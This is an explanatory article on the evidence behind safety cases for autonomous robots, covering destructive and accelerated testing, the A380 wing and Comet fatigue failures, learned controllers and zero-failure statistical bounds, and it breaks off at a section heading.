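# Safety case evidence for autonomous robots, from destructive testing to field failure

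## Safety cases, failure rates and learned controllers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Railways, nuclear plants and armed forces have long used safety cases, and developers of driverless cars and other autonomous robots now write them too. Some of the evidence comes from destructive tests, in which engineers load or wear a specimen until it fails. The rest comes from calculation, simulation, trials of the whole machine and records of its use. Destructive testing suits struts and gears well, but an autonomous robot also carries software that decides where to step and what to grasp, and developers increasingly train this software. For trained software, it is much less clear how far good test results support a claim that the robot will be safe over years of work among people.

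### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires a safety case's argument and evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words for autonomous systems.

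Such a case has three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that could be false, such as that a robot's leg will not break during a year of service. The evidence is any information relevant to the claim, and ASEMS allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a leg strut survived thirty million load cycles on a rig. That result supports the claim only if the robot loads the strut fewer than thirty million times in a year, no load in service exceeds those on the rig, and production struts match the one that engineers tested. Each of these conditions is a further claim that needs its own evidence, so a folder of test reports alone is not a safety case.

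The safety claims for a whole robot form a tree. Hawkins and colleagues start with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into one claim about operation within the conditions the designers defined and another about what happens when the robot strays outside them. The first is supported by claims that the developers have identified the hazardous scenarios, that the chosen operating rules address those scenarios, and that the design follows the rules. They leave it to others to define "sufficiently safe", since the definition depends on how people perceive the risk, what benefits they get from accepting it, and what they consider ethically tolerable.

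The organisation that develops the machine usually writes the safety case and normally wants to conclude that the machine is safe, so other people need to review it. In British defence projects, under the ASEMS procedure, qualified staff prepare the documents, independent specialists review them where necessary, and outside regulators receive them where their approval is required. Road vehicle regulation is moving towards a similar division of labour. European Union law already requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to document that its driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes new UN rules under which the manufacturer supplies claims, arguments and evidence, and an approval authority or designated assessor reviews them. The responsible UN forum adopted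 those rules in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The binding version still has to pass a treaty procedure. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

Reviewers in different industries want fairly similar things from a safety case. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear sites, railways and aviation. The participants asked for simulation as well as physical trials, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and proof that human operators can intervene. They also wanted tests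 showing that the safety systems are independent of the AI. These systems, such as an emergency stop or a force limit, are meant to prevent harm when the main controller errs.

### Breakage, design error and bad decisions

A safety case is mainly about hazardous failures, which are those that can injure someone. A robot toppling onto a worker is a hazardous failure, whereas a robot halting in an aisle with a box in its hands and needing a restart is not. The distinction depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, since the same fall does no harm in an empty aisle. Stopping can also be unsafe, because a two-legged robot that loses power while walking falls over. A count of all malfunctions in a trial is therefore a poor measure of how many were dangerous, and it can make a robot look more or less dangerous than it is.

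Failures also differ in their cause. Parts wear out or break at different times in different robots, and replacing the part fixes that robot. A design error, such as a wrong formula in the software or a bracket drawn too thin, is present in every robot of that design from the first day and causes failures whenever the triggering conditions occur. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) calls the first kind random hardware failures and the second kind systematic failures, and counts software among the causes of systematic failures.

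People disagree about whether a systematic failure can be given a probability. The engineering-software firm itemis holds that such a probability is meaningless, and that strict rules for specification, design and checking must take its place. This view has some merit, because an error is either in the code or not. But the circumstances that trigger the error occur with some frequency, which is a valid quantity even if it is hard to measure. Any attempt to give a failure rate for a robot's software relies on that frequency.

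Autonomous machines can also fail while every part works. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe an autonomous system as a cycle in which it senses, builds a model of its surroundings, decides, and acts. The model may be wrong, as when the vision software classifies a crouching worker as a carton. The robot may also make a bad decision from a correct model, as when it identifies the worker but still swings a load through the space beside her. The usual definition of failure doesn't fit these cases well. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a failure is an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", but this robot functions as it did before. Car makers have a separate standard for this problem, called "safety of the intended functionality".

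### What a failure rate is

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or scenario under stated operating conditions. Operating conditions are the situations that a machine is meant to handle, together with how often each occurs, and the second half of that definition matters more than it may appear to. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the rate as an average:

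failure rate = sum over all scenarios x of P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting scenario x, and f(x) is 1 if the system is unsafe in that scenario and 0 if it is safe. P(x) depends mostly on where the robot works and f(x) mostly on the robot itself, but the robot also affects P(x) because people behave differently around a machine that moves oddly.

The same calculation works for failures per hour. Suppose a robot falls on average once in 10,000 hours on dry floors and once in 100 hours on wet ones. In a warehouse where the floors are wet 1% of the time, its rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one fall in 5,000 hours. In a building where the floors are wet 10% of the time, the same robot falls about once in 920 hours. A failure rate therefore means little without the operating conditions it applies to.

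Confidence is a separate matter that concerns how engineers estimate the failure rate. They cannot observe the rate directly, so they estimate it from the number of test hours and failures, and a dangerous machine can by chance fail rarely during testing. A confidence bound is a limit on the failure rate, computed by a method that is wrong no more than a stated percentage of the time. If engineers repeated the whole test programme many times, a 95% upper bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. More testing can lower the bound without making the robot any safer.

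### How developers make a learned controller

A learned controller is software that chooses a robot's actions and that developers produce by training it on data or simulated experience. It is usually a neural network, which turns sensor readings into motor commands through a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In imitation learning, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each instant. A training program then gradually adjusts the weights until the network, given the recorded readings, produces nearly the recorded commands. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations. Developers write a reward function that scores how well the network controls a simulated robot, commonly thousands of copies at once, for instance with points for speed and deductions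 for falls. The training program shifts the weights towards actions that scored well. Since no simulator matches a real floor exactly, developers often vary friction, payload and motor strength between attempts, hoping that the range covers real conditions.

In hand-written control code, an engineer can state a rule, such as that the robot must slow down when a person comes within two metres. A reviewer can find that rule in the code, compare it with the requirement and test it at 1.9 and 2.1 metres. A trained network has no such line of code to check. McDermid and colleagues point out that it learns from experience of the task, so nobody defines its objectives directly. Developers specify them indirectly through demonstrations or a reward function, and a reward that penalises falls but not closeness to people does not train the robot to keep its distance. A programmer can correct one rule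 and look for side effects in the code that uses it, while retraining a network to fix a fault may change the robot's behaviour in unrelated situations. As with ordinary software, if the weights stay fixed after training, every robot that runs the same version has the same weaknesses.

### Target figures and standards

The best-known target comes from aviation. For a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, the FAA gives an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, one in a billion. For conditions that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, the figure is 10⁻⁷. The billion has a rather homely origin, which the FAA traces to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents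 came from the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred system failures that could be catastrophic, and shared the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure applies to one failure condition at a time. The FAA adds that it is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough if experience suggests the failure can occur. Engineers support the claim that a system meets the figure mainly by analysing combinations of independent failures, because direct testing could hardly demonstrate it.

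Factory equipment follows IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which the IEC defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below. For functions in frequent use, the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limits as one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one per million hours at SIL 2. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of the version for machinery, gives the same limits and ties them to random hardware failures. A SIL 2 rating for an emergency stop is therefore little evidence about the safety of the rest of the robot, and no evidence about how often the controller will make the stop necessary.

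ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in their electrical and electronic systems. UL 4600 requires a safety case for products that operate without human supervision, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) lists self-assessment and independent assessment as ways to check conformity. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used road vehicles as its example, but many of its prompts also apply to other machines. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, it set no pass/fail criteria for safety, so a developer who follows it must take a numerical threshold from elsewhere or argue for safety without one. A standard for humanoid robots is still in preparation.

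Other published failure rates need careful comparison because their units differ. He and colleagues cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars, which half of the respondents in a survey would accept, and a rate of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. At the second rate, a robot that picks sixty items an hour would fail about once every 167 hours, or roughly once a week if it worked continuously. That may be tolerable for dropped parcels, but it could not be a limit on injuries.

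### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical two-legged robot carries boxes in a warehouse where people also work. Its maker plans a fleet of 100, each running 20 hours a day, and sets a target of at most one injurious failure per million operating hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The target covers the whole machine and every cause, from a snapped ankle joint to a misjudged step. If the maker divided the target equally among ten hazards, as the Concorde regulators did with theirs, each hazard would be allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour.

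The fleet accumulates 2,000 robot-hours a day, or 730,000 a year. If the robots fail at exactly the target rate, the maker should expect 0.73 injurious failures a year, with a slightly more than even chance of at least one. One prototype on the same schedule would need 137 years to complete a million hours. The full fleet would need 500 days, all of them spent among the people the safety case is supposed to protect. The maker therefore has to reach a judgement before then, from less evidence, which requires three inferences.

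A safety case based on tests relies on three inferences. The first is from prototypes to products. Engineers break a handful of prototypes, perhaps built by hand, and draw conclusions about a hundred production robots made from other batches of steel and probably running a later version of the software. The second is from test results to a failure rate. Engineers observe few or no hazardous failures in a few thousand hours and conclude that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. The third is from test conditions to the field. Even a perfectly measured rate from a dry test floor applies only to that floor and that mix of situations, and the warehouse will have its own mix of spilled liquid, torn packaging and people who step out from behind a pallet.

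## What breaking a prototype measures

The inference from prototypes to products begins in the test laboratory, where engineers break parts in different kinds of tests whose results are not interchangeable. An ultimate-load test shows how much load a part can carry, an accelerated life test shows how long it lasts, and a highly accelerated life test (HALT) shows where it is weakest.

### Ultimate-load tests

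Aircraft designers work with a limit load, which is the largest load they expect in service, and an ultimate load, which is one and a half times the limit load. *Strength and deformation* (2010), a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The margin allows for unforeseen loads and for parts weaker than the one tested.

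Engineers rarely prove this by testing alone. A wing has many critical combinations of bending, shear and twisting, and a test to ultimate load often deforms the specimen permanently, so engineers cannot test them all on one wing. According to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), most of the evidence is calculation, and the tests check it. Engineers load the structure, measure how it stretches and bends, and compare the readings with their computer model's predictions. If the two agree, they rely on the model for the loads they did not apply.

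A manufacturer may also rely on tests without calculation, but if the structure has only one load path, the manufacturer must raise the test loads to allow for variation in the material. For metals, the FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15. A robot's shin is usually a single load path, since nothing else holds the robot up when it snaps.

The Airbus A380 fell short in this test and still entered service. Its wings broke on a ground rig in Toulouse on 14 February 2006, going by the date in AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). They had already carried the limit load, and engineers were raising the load towards the ultimate level. Both wings cracked between the engines at the same moment, with the wingtips more than 24 feet above their resting position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*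 puts the break 3.3% short of the target, at about 1.45 times the limit load.

Airbus did not break a second wing. Flight International quoted Noel Forgeard, joint head of its parent company EADS, as ruling out a repeat because Airbus had enough evidence that the wing was good. Airbus engineers analysed the break and designed a small set of reinforcements. They took their findings to the European Aviation Safety Agency, which approved the approach, as Kingsley-Jones reported in the same magazine. Airbus fitted the reinforcements to aircraft already in production and planned to build them into the components of later wings. Certification followed in December 2006.

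The FAA guidance offers some support for this decision, because it makes the need for more testing after an early break depend on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test still supports the analysis. Airbus knew where the wing had cracked and at what load, and its model had predicted the breaking load to within about 3%. But the model had overestimated the wing's strength, and AIN suggests that earlier weight savings may have left no margin to absorb the error. Airbus never loaded the reinforced wing to breaking, so the evidence for it was the corrected calculation.

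A robot maker can test a leg in the same way and compare the result with a model of the leg. The test measures the leg's strength, but not how often the robot will meet a load that could break it, or whether much smaller loads will crack it after millions of steps.

### Accelerated life tests

Parts that should last for years rarely fail in a test of a few months under normal conditions. Engineers therefore make the conditions harsher and convert the resulting lifetimes to normal use with an acceleration factor, which is the ratio of life in normal use to life in the test.

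The simplest way to speed up a test is to run the part more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half of the bearings fail within about ten months. A robot maker can likewise cycle a knee joint day and night, provided that the number of cycles it lasts does not depend on the pace. A toaster run without pauses between slices gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, and a knee motor may do the same, in which case the test could understate its life. A fast test can also overstate life, as with some parts of copying machines, which last for more cycles when the machine prints faster.

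A robot's leg also bears loads of many sizes. Miner's rule, a common way to combine them, treats each load cycle as using up a fraction of the part's life. Suppose rig tests show that a shin breaks after 100 million ordinary steps, or after one million steps down a ramp with a full box. A year with 26 million ordinary steps and 200,000 ramp steps then uses up 0.26 + 0.20, or 46% of the shin's life. The rule doesn't account for the order in which the loads arrive, which matters for the Comet airliner described below.

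Heat speeds up the chemical changes that age adhesives, insulation and electronic parts. The usual model is the Arrhenius relationship, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s:

acceleration factor = exp[ Eₐ × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test) ]

The temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Eₐ is the activation energy, in electronvolts (eV), which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. Suppose the motor electronics in the warehouse robot run at 40°C and the maker tests them at 85°C. The temperature term in brackets is then 0.000401, and multiplying it by 11,605 gives 4.66. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the factor is exp(0.7 × 4.66), or about 26. With 0.5 eV, it is about 10. A thousand hours in the oven would therefore represent either 26,000 or 10,000 hours of use. For a robot that works 7,300 hours a year, that is either three and a half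 years or about seventeen months.

Engineers often know the activation energy only roughly. For an adhesive-bonded component that Escobar and Meeker discuss, experience suggested a value between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor at 120°C could be anywhere from 13 to 46. Testing at several temperatures narrows the range, but the temperature of most interest usually provides the least information. In one test of an electronic device, 14 of 15 units failed at 80°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C, 10 of 100 at 40°C, and none of 30 at 10°C, the temperature of normal use. The estimated life at 10°C therefore came mostly from a line fitted to the results at higher temperatures.

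The choice of formula fitted to test results can matter as much as the results themselves. Escobar and Meeker report an analysis of tests on metal springs, whose life depends on how far each cycle compresses them. With the usual formula for that dependence, a tenth of the springs would fail within 900 million cycles at a light compression, compared with 84 million under a different formula. The data favoured the first formula but could not rule out the second.

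Harsh test conditions can also cause kinds of failure that never occur in normal use. Engineers tested light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents, and a new failure mode appeared at the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps. When they included the results from that setting, their model predicted physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so they excluded those results from the final analysis. The impossible lifetimes exposed the problem, but a milder case could have produced a wrong lifetime that looked reasonable.

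Some specialists therefore distrust large acceleration factors. Escobar and Meeker cite Evans, who accepted factors of about 10 but thought much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, the factor of 26 for the robot's electronics needs good physical evidence.

An acceleration factor also applies to only one failure mechanism. Heating a whole robot to 85°C might age its capacitors 26 times as fast, but it would not loosen its bolts at 26 times the usual rate or expose its walking software to more people. In a paper on accelerated testing, Meeker and his co-authors list life tests of complete systems and extreme extrapolation as pitfalls. Makers do better to test joints, batteries and circuit boards separately and combine the results by calculation.

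### Highly accelerated life tests

IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023) expands HALT as "highly accelerated limit test" and says the name "highly accelerated life test" is an error, because the test "does not provide information on life duration". Technicians expose a unit to increasing heat, cold or vibration until it stops working, then increase the stress until it breaks permanently. They find the part that failed, strengthen it and continue testing. A breaking point close to the specified limit, or one that varies widely between units, indicates a weakness in the design.

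Someone still has to judge whether each failure could happen in use. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove a failure that occurred only under extreme stress and that customers would never have seen. The opposite mistake, dismissing a real weakness as an artifact of the test, is worse for safety, and a team under time pressure may make it.

HALT does not give a failure rate, because engineers have no dependable way to convert results from such extreme stresses to normal conditions. They also change the design after each failure, so the units that broke differ from the final product. Some people have still proposed using HALT to show that a product is reliable. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes extreme cases in which engineers test a minimal number of units, often made before full production, under a single very high stress. Meeker and his co-authors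 count predicting life from HALT as a pitfall. In a safety case, HALT can usefully support the claim that the developers looked hard for weak points and fixed those they found, but it does not quantify the remaining risk.

### From breaking strength to a failure probability

A measured strength becomes more useful when engineers compare it with the loads in the field. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot breaks five leg joints and finds a mean strength of 300 newton-metres (Nm, a unit of turning force), with a standard deviation of 20 Nm. Sensors on trial robots record the peak loads, such as those from a stumble with a full box, and these have a mean of 180 Nm and a standard deviation of 25 Nm. The average joint is therefore 1.67 times as strong as the average peak load. This ratio is not directly comparable with the 1.5 that aviation requires, because aviation compares strength with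 the largest expected load.

A joint breaks when a peak exceeds its strength. If strength and load vary independently and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the margin between them is normal as well:

mean margin = 300 − 180 = 120 Nm

standard deviation of the margin = √(20² + 25²) ≈ 32 Nm

A break requires a margin below zero, which is 3.75 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of a break is about 9 in 100,000 per peak. If such a peak occurred once an hour and every break injured someone, the rate of injurious failures would be roughly ninety times the maker's target of one per million hours.

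The probability applies to a new joint at its first peak. Weak joints tend to break early, so those that survive are stronger than average and the failure rate falls, at least until wear sets in. About 4% of the joints would break over the first thousand peaks, whereas applying the first-peak probability to every peak would give 8.5%.

A more serious problem is that five specimens reveal little about how much joints vary. The five may by chance have been unusually alike. If strengths are normally distributed, the 95% upper confidence bound on their standard deviation is

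20 × √(4 / 0.711) ≈ 47 Nm

where 4 is the number of specimens minus one and 0.711 comes from the table of the chi-squared distribution. With 47 Nm in place of 20, the standard deviation of the margin grows to about 54 Nm, and the probability of a break rises to about 1 in 80 per peak. The same five broken joints thus give a best estimate of 9 in 100,000 and a cautious estimate some 140 times larger. Thirty specimens with the same spread would bring the bound down to about 26 Nm and the cautious estimate to about 1 in 2,500.

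More specimens would not settle whether the bell curve is right. In this example, most breaks occur when a joint with a strength near 250 Nm meets a load of about the same size. Only about one joint in a hundred is that weak, so a sample of five has a 95% chance of containing none. The calculation extends the curve to strengths for which the engineers have no data. A faulty batch of castings could put a few 200 Nm joints into the fleet, even though such joints are practically impossible under the bell curve.

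A cruder remedy is to make the joint much stronger. With a mean strength of 450 Nm, even the cautious standard deviation of 47 Nm gives a failure probability of about 1 in 4 million per peak, provided that the stronger joints vary no more than the old ones. Strengthening the joint adds weight, and a heavier leg puts larger loads on its own joints. Still, a generous margin reduces the risk from several unknowns at once, while a larger sample only improves the measurement of one.

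### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, shows how a careful test programme can lead to a badly wrong estimate of an aircraft's lifetime. Its cabin was pressurised, so each flight stretched the skin once. The working pressure difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in other airliners. Regulations required a cabin to withstand one and a third times the working pressure without permanent deformation, and to have a design strength of twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to twice.

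*Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the public inquiry into the later accidents, gives the reasoning behind these figures. The company, the Air Registration Board and other experts believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail in service from fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated smaller loads. They were using a test of the cabin's strength to judge how long it would last.

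De Havilland tested a 26-foot front section of the Comet's cabin, with typical windows. Its engineers pressurized the section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and then another 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure. Passenger flights began in May 1952. Over the following year officials drafted fatigue requirements for pressure cabins, and in July 1953 the company returned to the same section and applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times. In September, after some 18,000 loadings in all, the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because the company intended the cabin to last 10,000 flights and no Comet had made more than about 800 when the July tests began.

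On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The operator withdrew its Comets, and engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the breakup. Nobody then suspected fatigue of the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April G-ALYY broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing all 21 people on board.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet, G-ALYU, into a water tank. Engineers filled the cabin with water and pumped more in and out to imitate flights, while other equipment bent the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a burst in the tank would do far less damage than a burst in air. G-ALYU had made 1,230 flights before the test, and after another 1,830 simulated flights the cabin burst from the corner of a window. Strain gauges near a matching window showed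 that the stress in the metal at the edge was more than 40,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, which was an average over two or three inches of skin.

| Cabin | Earlier loading to twice working pressure | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Yes | about 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, water tank | No | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | No | 1,290 |
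| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | No | 900 |

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the long life of the front section largely to cold-working, a change in metal stretched beyond its elastic range. Kobayashi and Terada explain the mechanism in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*. The strength test at double pressure permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the corners. Each later pressurisation had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the metal apart, so cracks took much longer to form. No production Comet had gone to double pressure, so the test specimen resisted cracking better than the production aircraft did.

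Other differences may have contributed. The front section was closed off by a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, and it lacked some of the windows of a real cabin. The inquiry's technical advisers could not tell whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker. Cabins also vary ordinarily, and one witness told the inquiry that nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in life by at least nine to one. Among the three complete aircraft, the longest-lived, G-ALYU, lasted 3.4 times as long as the shortest-lived, G-ALYY, which is well within that range, while the front section lasted twenty times as long as G-ALYY.

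Given that nine-to-one range, one specimen that lasted 18,000 cycles could not establish a safe life of 10,000, even if it had not been cold-worked. If the front section tested in 1953 happened to be a strong example, a weak cabin of the same design might have failed after 2,000 cycles.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the specimen's life. He had thought the margin was large enough to cover this effect, and the inquiry found that reasonable given what people knew at the time. His judgement would have been sound if the effect had been small, but nobody had measured it.

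*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes later tests on another Comet, G-ALYR, which applied cabin pressure without the wing loads that G-ALYU had undergone. The first failure came after about twice as many cycles, and cracks grew at about a quarter of the speed. The paper concludes that the simplified loads in full-scale fatigue tests are likely to give a longer life than service would. Even with the paint removed, many cracks were already about a quarter of an inch long when first seen, and by that length roughly 90% of the life had gone. Routine inspection is therefore a weak safeguard when a test has overestimated the life.

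According to the FAA, British rules changed in July 1956 to require manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a whole cabin that had not already been used in strength tests. Robot makers may find this rule inconvenient, because prototypes are expensive and a leg that has survived a drop test looks fit for the endurance rig. That leg could last longer than a new one, as the Comet's test cabin did, or fail sooner if the drop started a crack. Either way, it does not represent the legs that customers will receive.

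### Conditions for a valid inference

Engineers can use broken specimens to predict how a product will behave in the field only if the failure mechanism is the same in the test and the field, damage grows with load, they know the field loads, and the specimens represent the product.

Engineers can often check the failure mechanism by looking at the broken parts. The Royal Aircraft Establishment did this with the Comet and found the same basic type of failure in the wreckage from Elba as in the cabin in the tank, which made the tank test convincing evidence about the accident. The diodes failed in a new way at 130°C, so their results were useless for predicting life at room temperature. A robot maker should compare joints that failed on the rig with joints that failed in trials, rather than assume that two broken gears broke for the same reason.

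An engineer who argues that a part will survive normal use because it survived worse treatment is assuming that damage grows with load. The IEC bases all accelerated testing on a version of this assumption, that stresses cause damage which accumulates over a product's life. Metal under load usually behaves this way, but an early overload protected the Comet's window corners against later cycles. The assumption is even less reliable for a learned controller, which may still fail in a situation people find easy after succeeding in one they find hard.

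Field loads are harder to determine for a robot than for an airliner. An airliner pressurises its cabin once per flight, but even so the tank test left out engine vibration and the shocks of take-off and landing. One of the investigators suggested that G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles might correspond to about 2,500 real flights. HBK (2026), a company that sells test equipment, points out that robots rarely repeat a uniform cycle of work, because tasks, surroundings and users keep changing. The robot's software also sets many of the loads. An update that makes the robot walk faster or step down harder changes the mean of 180 Nm and the deviation of 25 Nm in the joint example, even though the joint itself is unchanged. The maker would then have to record the loads again before relying on the old strength tests.

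Test specimens can differ from the product in design, manufacture or history. The A380 test wings came from an early set, and Airbus later refined the design. The Comet's front section differed from production cabins in construction and history. A skilled machinist may make a robot's prototype legs, while a foundry casts hundreds of production legs a week. Tests on a few legs taken at random from the production line are better evidence than tests on many hand-made ones, even though the larger sample gives a tighter confidence bound. That bound covers only chance variation among parts like those tested.

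For most mechanical parts, engineers can check these conditions with measurements, and the remaining doubt shrinks as they test more specimens, make the part stronger and collect more field data. Destructive tests can then strongly support a limited claim, such as that a leg joint will not break in its first two years under recorded loads, but they provide no evidence that the robot will step in the right place.

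### What robot makers have published

Public accounts of humanoid robots can include little of this kind of evidence. Boston Dynamics (2026) describes the development of its robot Atlas up to the production version of January 2026, with the first deliveries due that year at Hyundai and Google DeepMind. The company mentions "hardware and reliability development" and says Atlas is built to operate continuously, be safe around people and be serviced in the field, but it gives no figures for joint life, battery tests or falls. Because the account is a marketing text, the missing figures do not suggest that the company skipped the tests, and it may well share results privately with customers or assessors.

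HBK gives a reason why such results would be hard to summarise anyway. It says that mechanical wear, electronic stress, sensing and control affect one another in robots, so failures spread from one subsystem to the next. For instance, a worn gear could make a joint angle less accurate, causing the robot to place its foot badly and load the gear even more. HBK sells durability-testing equipment and so benefits from this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. Testing a joint alone on a rig would not reproduce that cycle.

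To use a maker's durability figure, an assessor needs to know how many specimens the engineers tested, what loads they applied, how each specimen failed and which hardware version it came from. If the maker states only that a knee "survived ten million cycles", the assessor can't tell whether one knee did so or fifty, or whether the cycles included a stumble with a full box. For falls, the assessor also needs to know the height, the robot's posture and the type of floor. Separate tests of the emergency stop and of controlled collapse are needed to show what happens to people nearby when a joint fails.

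## Estimating a failure rate from tests with few or no failures

Destructive tests measure how much load a leg joint can carry, but the warehouse robot's target is at most one failure that causes injury per million hours, from any cause. To support that figure directly, the maker has to run complete robots and count their hazardous failures. Most trials produce few or none. A count of zero limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero.

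### The rule of three

Suppose a robot attempts a task n times, each attempt fails with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot with a large p is unlikely to produce a clean record, so an engineer who has such a record can look for the value of p at which it would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

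p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per trial is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a robot that lifts 300 boxes without dropping one, the bound is about 1%. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 is −4.605.

A walking robot can fail at any moment, so its failure rate is better measured per hour than per attempt. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, so 3,000 hours without a failure support an upper bound of one failure per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.

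*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a 95% bound does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it. To give a probability for the rate itself, engineers must also state what they believed about it before the test.

### Allowing for failures

The same reasoning works when the robot does fail. After k failures in T hours, the engineer looks for the expected number of failures, m, at which k or fewer would have had only a 5% chance:

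e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

The bound on the rate is then m/T. For the warehouse robot, with its target of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a fleet that accumulates 730,000 hours a year, the results are:

| Hazardous failures seen | Multiplier m | Hours needed to support the target | Time for the fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 million | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.74 million | 6.5 years |
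| 2 | 6.30 | 6.30 million | 8.6 years |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.75 million | 10.6 years |

A single prototype would need 411 years of testing for the first row. A trial that a maker could afford before launch might use ten prototypes for six months, or 36,500 hours. With no hazardous failures, the upper bound on the hazardous failure rate would be 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 82 times the target. At that rate, the fleet would cause about 60 injuries a year. The robot may be far safer, but the trial cannot rule out that rate.

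A robot that just meets the target would also be unlikely to pass the full test. It would have three hazardous failures on average in three million hours, so its chance of having none is 5%. A robot with half the target rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is more likely to pass robots that are better than the target. If the maker ran 7.75 million hours and accepted up to three failures, the robot with half the target rate would pass 46% of the time.

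The maker has to choose the length of the test and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose it plans a test of three million hours, has one failure, and then extends the test to 4.74 million hours. A robot exactly at the target rate has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing at the second. Its total chance of being wrongly accepted is therefore 7.6%, and each further extension would increase it.

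### Repairs and updates

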